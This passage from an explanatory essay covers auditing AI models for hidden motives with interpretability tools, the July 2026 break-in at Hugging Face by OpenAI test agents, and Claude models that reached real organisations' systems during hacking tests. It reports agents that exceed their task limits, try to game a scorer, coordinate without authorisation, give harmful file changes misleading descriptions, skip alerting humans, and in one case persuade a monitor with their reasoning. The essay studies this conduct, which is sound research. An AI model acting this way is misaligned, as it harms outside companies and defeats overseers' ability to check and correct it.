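Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three found the objective. Between them, those three probed the model's behaviour in conversation, searched its training data and used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of directions that researchers label by looking at the texts that activate them. The fourth team could only converse with the model, without access to its parameters or training data.

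Human teams can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore repeated it in July 2025 with AI investigators that had similar tools. A single investigator succeeded 13% of the time and often stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Tools for looking inside the model and for searching its training data were key to success.

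Success in this game was a smaller achievement than finding a motive in an ordinary model would be, because researchers had implanted a single objective to find. Anthropic warns that implanted behaviour may not resemble behaviour that arises by itself. In a later audit, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so the result gives little assurance about models that hide.

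### Turning internal activity into words

Activations are lists of numbers, and an investigator would find descriptions of them easier to work with. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., published by Anthropic in July 2026) provides a simple kind of description with the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

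The calculation starts by measuring how a tiny change in an activation at one layer alters activations at the last layer, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging this over a thousand prompts gives a table of numbers, J, for each layer. The model already has a fixed table, W, that turns a final activation into a score for every token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the lens applies both to an activation h:

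scores = W·J·h

The highest-scoring tokens form the readout. Averaging across contexts shows what the activation generally makes the model likely to say, not just its effect in one context. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the readout included "halfway" and "done", though neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

In a model trained to please biased reward models, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". In a model disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". Gurnee and colleagues check such readouts by changing the activations. Removing the directions behind words such as "fake" and "fictional", which marked the model's recognition of a test, could reveal hidden harmful behaviour. This is stronger evidence than the words alone because it links them to the model's behaviour.

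The lens works with concepts that fit in a single token, and its inventors call it approximate and incomplete. A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. "Secretly" near the monitor code could mean that the agent meant to hide something, or that it was thinking about agents that might.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in whole phrases. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation between activations.

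In one test, the prompt asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions implied a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers edited a description so that even numbers brought a penalty, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, even though the edit did not specify a number to produce. The set-up was fragile and did not replicate on the version of the model that outside customers use.

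*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports behaviour closer to the monitor case. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra access to a system and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of the model's activations presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

With this tool, AI investigators could solve the hidden-objective game without access to the training data. A typical investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found this described as exploiting a known bias. But the result depended on the layer. Descriptions from a later layer often named particular biases without mentioning reward models, so an investigator who looked only there might have found the biases and missed what connected them.

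### How a description can be plausible and wrong

The reconstruction test checks whether a description contains enough information to rebuild an activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that this is different from checking whether the description is true of the activation. A postcode lets someone find a house without describing the building. Similarly, a sentence about wanting to escape notice might help the reconstructor find the right activation even if the model had no such motive.

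Steering does not fully settle the matter either. In the odd-number experiment, the edited description may have acted like a new instruction in the prompt. The result connects the altered state to the model's choice, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain answer. The same intervention could affect any of these.

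Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the verbaliser made many false claims about the text the model had been reading. For a passage about Korean history, for instance, it named a chronicle that the passage did not include. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. These patterns may not hold for claims about motives, which nobody can check against the text.

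Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by briefly rewarding statements that another model could verify. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Training longer on reconstruction alone also made the tool worse at some tasks, including revealing the steps behind a mathematical answer, even as the rebuilt activations improved.

They also tested whether a description could help a judge decide if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither their improvements to the method nor training beyond the first 100 rounds raised its score. The activations may hold little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

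To identify the reason a model acted on, an investigator needs to know which features of the prompt caused the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave strong AI models a transcript and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Access to any of three tools for reading activations, including a natural language autoencoder, did not improve their predictions. The descriptions of the activations usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but a judge found that they explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where one existed.

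### Weighing internal evidence against the agent's account

Internal evidence can most directly test the coding agent's claim that it overlooked the effect on monitoring. If descriptions of its activations from just before the decision repeatedly mention agents' logs going unread, the agent had probably registered the effect. She should read activations from the original job, because those from its later reply may reflect her question.

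Even then, words about avoiding detection might appear in the verbaliser's output for innocent runs, because the monitor's files are about watching agents. To allow for this, she can look at the same point in runs where the agent kept the long logs, and in runs with a copy instructed to hide its logs.

To take invented figures, suppose an investigator starts out thinking there is an 80% chance that the motive was speed and a 20% chance that it was hiding. Descriptions mention avoiding detection in 60% of runs by copies that are hiding and 10% of runs by copies that are not. If she finds such a mention, hiding gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and speed gets 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so hiding is now 60% likely. If she finds none, the probability of speed rises from 80% to 90%. But if copies that are not hiding produced the mention in 30% of runs, speed would still be the likelier motive after she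 found one, at 67%. The comparison also has a limit, because a copy told to hide may not think like an agent that chose to.

Agreement between the agent's account and the verbaliser's description is weaker evidence when both could have the same source. The verbaliser began as a copy of the agent's model, with the same learned explanations for why coding agents take shortcuts, and the speed target is in the text that produced the activation. If both mention speed, the description therefore adds little to the account. Agreement on something that isn't in the transcript would count for more, if the engineer can confirm it independently.

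A conflict between the description and the agent's account is a reason to doubt the account, but it doesn't make the description true. The agent may also represent the benefit of going unread without that being why it acted. To test this, the engineer could find a direction for that thought, subtract it while the agent writes the code, and count how often the bug appears in 100 runs. If the bug becomes much rarer while the agent still understands the job, and subtracting a random direction has no such effect, the thought probably contributed to the decision. If nothing changes, either the thought played no part or she has the wrong direction, and a better test would be to rerun the job with customer invoices instead of agents' logs.

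## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: what the agents' reasoning showed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research study the transcripts at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in six days there. Few investigations into AI agents' motives have had so much material, but the researchers could take only some of the steps that the engineer took with her coding agent.

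### What happened

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Under the instructions, any other route counted as a failure. But the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, which made the task impossible for many agents. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

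From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. It had meant to isolate them, but on 8 July some discovered they could leave messages for each other on a shared server that supplied software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. On 11 July one of them found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and about 700 took part in the attack before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

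Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed. But the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer, the program that marks their work, would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not included that check. The agents spent days trying to get past the check they expected, and the attack grew out of this effort. An investigator who knew how the scorer worked, but not what the agents believed about it, would have found the attack pointless.

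### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) gave the first public explanation, saying that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions and were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, and they hoped that Hugging Face held records of other agents' attempts that might show how to pass anyway.

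The evidence comes from the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. The researchers had AI agents read the transcripts and tag every motive they found, so one attacking agent could have several.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other runs | 89 |
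| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI readers tagged each agent with 3.7 of these motives on average, and tagged at least 86 agents with both of the top two. When they had to pick a primary motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other runs for about 30%. The researchers think these two were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want the records of other runs to study the scorer. The researchers also had no time to check the tags in detail. Like the engineer's marks on her agent's transcript, a tag shows only that the agent mentioned a motive, and the agent may have joined for another reason.

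OpenAI's technical report came out on the same day as the outside researchers' report, 26 August, and still described the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. In both accounts, the agents wanted a passing score and were willing to cheat for it, but the accounts differ on how they tried to cheat. If the agents were after solutions, a company should guard its answer keys more closely, but if they were after the scorer, it should also remove impossible tasks and explain how it marks the others.

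A rerun could help decide between the two explanations, but it would need careful design. If OpenAI told the agents that the scorer checks only the flag, they would be certain to pass and have no reason to attack under either explanation. OpenAI could instead tell some agents that Hugging Face held solutions but nothing about the scorer, and tell others about the scorer but not the solutions.

Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that records of earlier attempts at its task might be there, although another agent had searched one collection and found nothing. It added that even failed attempts might contain new ideas, and that it had plenty of budget left and could help others. It seems to have had several weak reasons for the same act, which makes it hard to say that any one of them was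 the motive.

An agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work on the board had a more definite hope. It thought that Hugging Face's machines might also run the programs the agents had to break into, and that the agents could then replace those programs with easier ones. The researchers couldn't find out why some agents believed this. When the agents it had assigned to look found no such connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, which would fit with replacing the programs having been its aim. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget.

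The agents were probably after a score, since zeal for the assigned task would not explain why they worked so hard to get credit without doing it. OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were ones no model had ever solved, though these made up only 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, or 22%. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is further evidence that the agents wanted a score, and it fits the idea that agents turn to risky methods when honest work is worth almost nothing to them. But agents with impossible tasks also kept working for longer, which gave them more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part, so time may explain some of the difference.

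### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. For example, an agent might crash the program it had to break into, to see what the system would put in its place. If the program did not come back, the agent would almost certainly fail. The coordinating agent often appointed a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take part.

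Many volunteers thought they had already lost. Agents that had seen the calculated flag believed the scorer would find it in their transcripts and fail them, and they called themselves "poisoned". One such agent still had a very large budget and hesitated to end its run early. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

An agent in a hopeless position loses little by making a sacrifice, but that does not give it a reason to make one. Some of the experiments sent back information only after the volunteer had submitted its work and stopped running. One agent noted that it would never see the results of its own experiment, and called the act altruistic. That agent seems to have had a goal beyond its own score. Wijk and colleagues saw the same attitude elsewhere on the board. Agents usually shared their discoveries even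 when this did nothing for their own task, and the researchers noticed none that tried to benefit from others' work without contributing, though agents did prefer work that would also help them.

One agent also came under pressure from another. It had promised to crash its program and then tried to put this off for two hours. The other agent told it to keep its promise, saying that it had no score left to lose and that the information would "save hundreds". In its reasoning, the reluctant agent noted that the act was irreversible and that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget. It weighed this against fairness, the value to the others and its own poor chances, and appears to have decided to go through with the experiment. Earlier it had written, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

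In that one transcript, the agent believed its own chance was poor, showed loyalty to the group and obeyed under pressure. Its own words can't show which of these determined its choice, and it might have refused if any one had been missing. Another agent's choice suggests that the belief about its own chances was important. That agent had proposed an experiment of one of these kinds and set up a version on itself, but it thought it very likely had the right flag. It removed the experiment minutes before submitting its work because the risk to its own task outweighed the small benefit.

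To separate these influences, an investigator could rerun the reluctant agent's decision with a good chance of passing, then with nobody who would benefit from the result, and then without the repeated demands. She would also need to rerun it with the request coming from someone with no authority. Wijk and colleagues point out that agents may have taken messages on the board as instructions, and one researcher told them that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

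The agents' sacrifices in the Hugging Face case are also relevant to whether the coding agent might have blinded the monitor for the sake of later runs. They made those sacrifices for other runs, mostly of the same model. But those runs were active and asking for help, which is a much stronger prompt to act than the thought of a future run.

### What they knew, and whom they told

The agents generally knew that they were doing something nobody had asked for. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the researchers found strong evidence that agents often said so in their reasoning. They found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task, so the agents probably did not misunderstand the rules. At least some of them probably did not believe it was all a game either, because they wrote about a real security breach and a real researcher.

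A few agents held back. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another obtained a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It didn't use the key for that because of the "ethical risks", but it kept using stolen credentials. Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If that line reflects its actual reasons, the impossible task and the other agents' example both mattered more to it than the limit on scope.

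The group's judgement could have more effect. One agent found email credentials and considered using them to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. It suspected this might be improper, so it asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (getting access by manipulating a person), and the first agent obeyed. It treated the other agents as an authority on what was allowed, although they were carrying out an attack that many of them knew was out of bounds.

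Hardly any agent thought of telling a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six real examples, and none of these agents tried to send an alert. An AI reader that reviewed the examples reported three main reasons. Some agents thought that reporting was not part of their task. Others saw no easy way to do it, like the one that wrote, "We can notify? No user." And some raised the matter on the message board instead.

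The agents seem to have raised no alert because they understood their job narrowly. They put great effort into anything that might affect a score, and an alert would not have helped with that. The lack of an easy way to raise an alert explains little, because the agents never looked for one, even though they had reached the open internet by then and one of them had been ready to email a stranger about a dataset. An alert might also have ended the group's access, but the reasoning that the researchers quote gives little sign that agents kept quiet for this reason.

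The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but very rarely about hiding from people. The clearest exceptions were agents that gave harmful changes to Hugging Face's files bland, misleading descriptions. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. This suggests that the agents were not trying to escape oversight for its own sake, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because a model's reasoning can leave out what influenced it, and the researchers think their search may have missed subtler cases.

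### What training may have contributed

Wijk and colleagues agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI investigated this itself by searching the involved models' reasoning during training for similar behaviour. It found that cheating, mostly looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of files, had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

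It also found cases where training had rewarded agents for going outside the limits of their task. In one, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no setting for this. It gained control of the machine and changed the time directly, which also earned a reward. Agents did this kind of probing more and more often over one training run.

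The message board also had forerunners in training. OpenAI trains some of its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool left notes for each other in shared systems, and training reinforced this. Over the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be highly persistent.

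These findings support two of the rival explanations, the pursuit of a score and habits left over from training. The two are hard to separate here because the same rewards could have produced both. An agent might have searched every system within reach because it expected this to raise its score, or out of a habit of doing so when its tools failed. OpenAI's evidence is about its own models, and nobody outside the company has checked it. The outside researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

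### Which steps the investigators could take

| Step | What was possible |
|---|---|
| Settle the question | Wijk and colleagues agreed seven questions with OpenAI, including one on the agents' reasoning. |
| List rival explanations | AI readers tagged the motives they found, but nobody had time to check the tags closely. |
| Read the reasoning | The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning. |
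| Question the agents | They could not question the main model. |
| Check whether the agents could know their reasons | Nobody could do this without access to the model. |
| Rerun the situation with changes | The outside researchers could not do this with the main model, though OpenAI ran a related test. |
| Look inside the model | This would also have required the main model. |

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and closed it to research. This was a sensible way to contain a model that had just attacked another company, but it also cut off the most direct evidence about the model's motives. OpenAI kept copies in restricted storage, so a later investigation could still question the model or rerun the decisive moments under strict controls.

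GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, and 122 of the transcripts came from it. An investigator could in principle have continued some of those conversations and asked the agents why they joined the attack. The researchers instead used Sol to analyse the transcripts. The agents' answers would have revealed little about the main model, which was trained differently and did most of the damage.

To test the effect of instructions, OpenAI built a new evaluation of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI gives its customers' agents. This is encouraging for prevention, but it does not identify the motive, because the test changed several things at once and an agent might follow a clear limit whether it had been seeking a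 score or helping the others. The result also does not show that the agents were confused about the limits, since many had recognised that the attack was out of scope.

### How far to trust the reading of the transcripts

Even the step the researchers could complete depended on other AI agents. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the researchers had Sol read them and pick out passages for people to check. Sol's reports ran to well over a thousand pages, and the researchers often had to rely on its judgement.

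Sol made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and it often took on the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary did not plainly describe this as malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked another Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first summary may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the other agents on the board had approved it.

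About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on Sol, so the model reading the evidence was of the same kind as some of the attackers. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them, but they couldn't rule this out. Its bias is most likely to have affected the finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people, because a sympathetic reader would tend to miss or excuse deception. The finding that agents knew the attack was out of bounds is more reliable, because a reader inclined to defend them would have had less reason to report it.

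The transcripts were also incomplete, covering a little over 90% of the message board's activity in the week the researchers studied. Agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, in what the researchers judged to be obvious tests. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so many passages appear only in paraphrase. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Outside readers cannot check the interpretation of most passages.

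### The inquiry into Claude's incidents

Explanations for another set of incidents also changed as investigators learned more. Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July and found three cases in which Claude models had reached real organisations' systems during hacking tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a later assessment covered four cases, all in tests built by the same outside company. One model uploaded a malicious software package, another attacked several outside systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The Next Web says the test environment had accidentally given the model false information, which it believed.

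If a model acted on a mistaken belief of that kind, it may not have wished to harm outsiders. However, noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the later assessment contradicts the explanation Anthropic gave in July. Anthropic also found that the models' reasoning had been biased, and that one model's reasoning had persuaded the monitor assigned to check it. If these findings are right, a model may write that its target is not real because this lets it carry on, and an AI reader may then accept the claim. An investigator could test for this by giving the model clear evidence that the target is real and seeing whether it stops.
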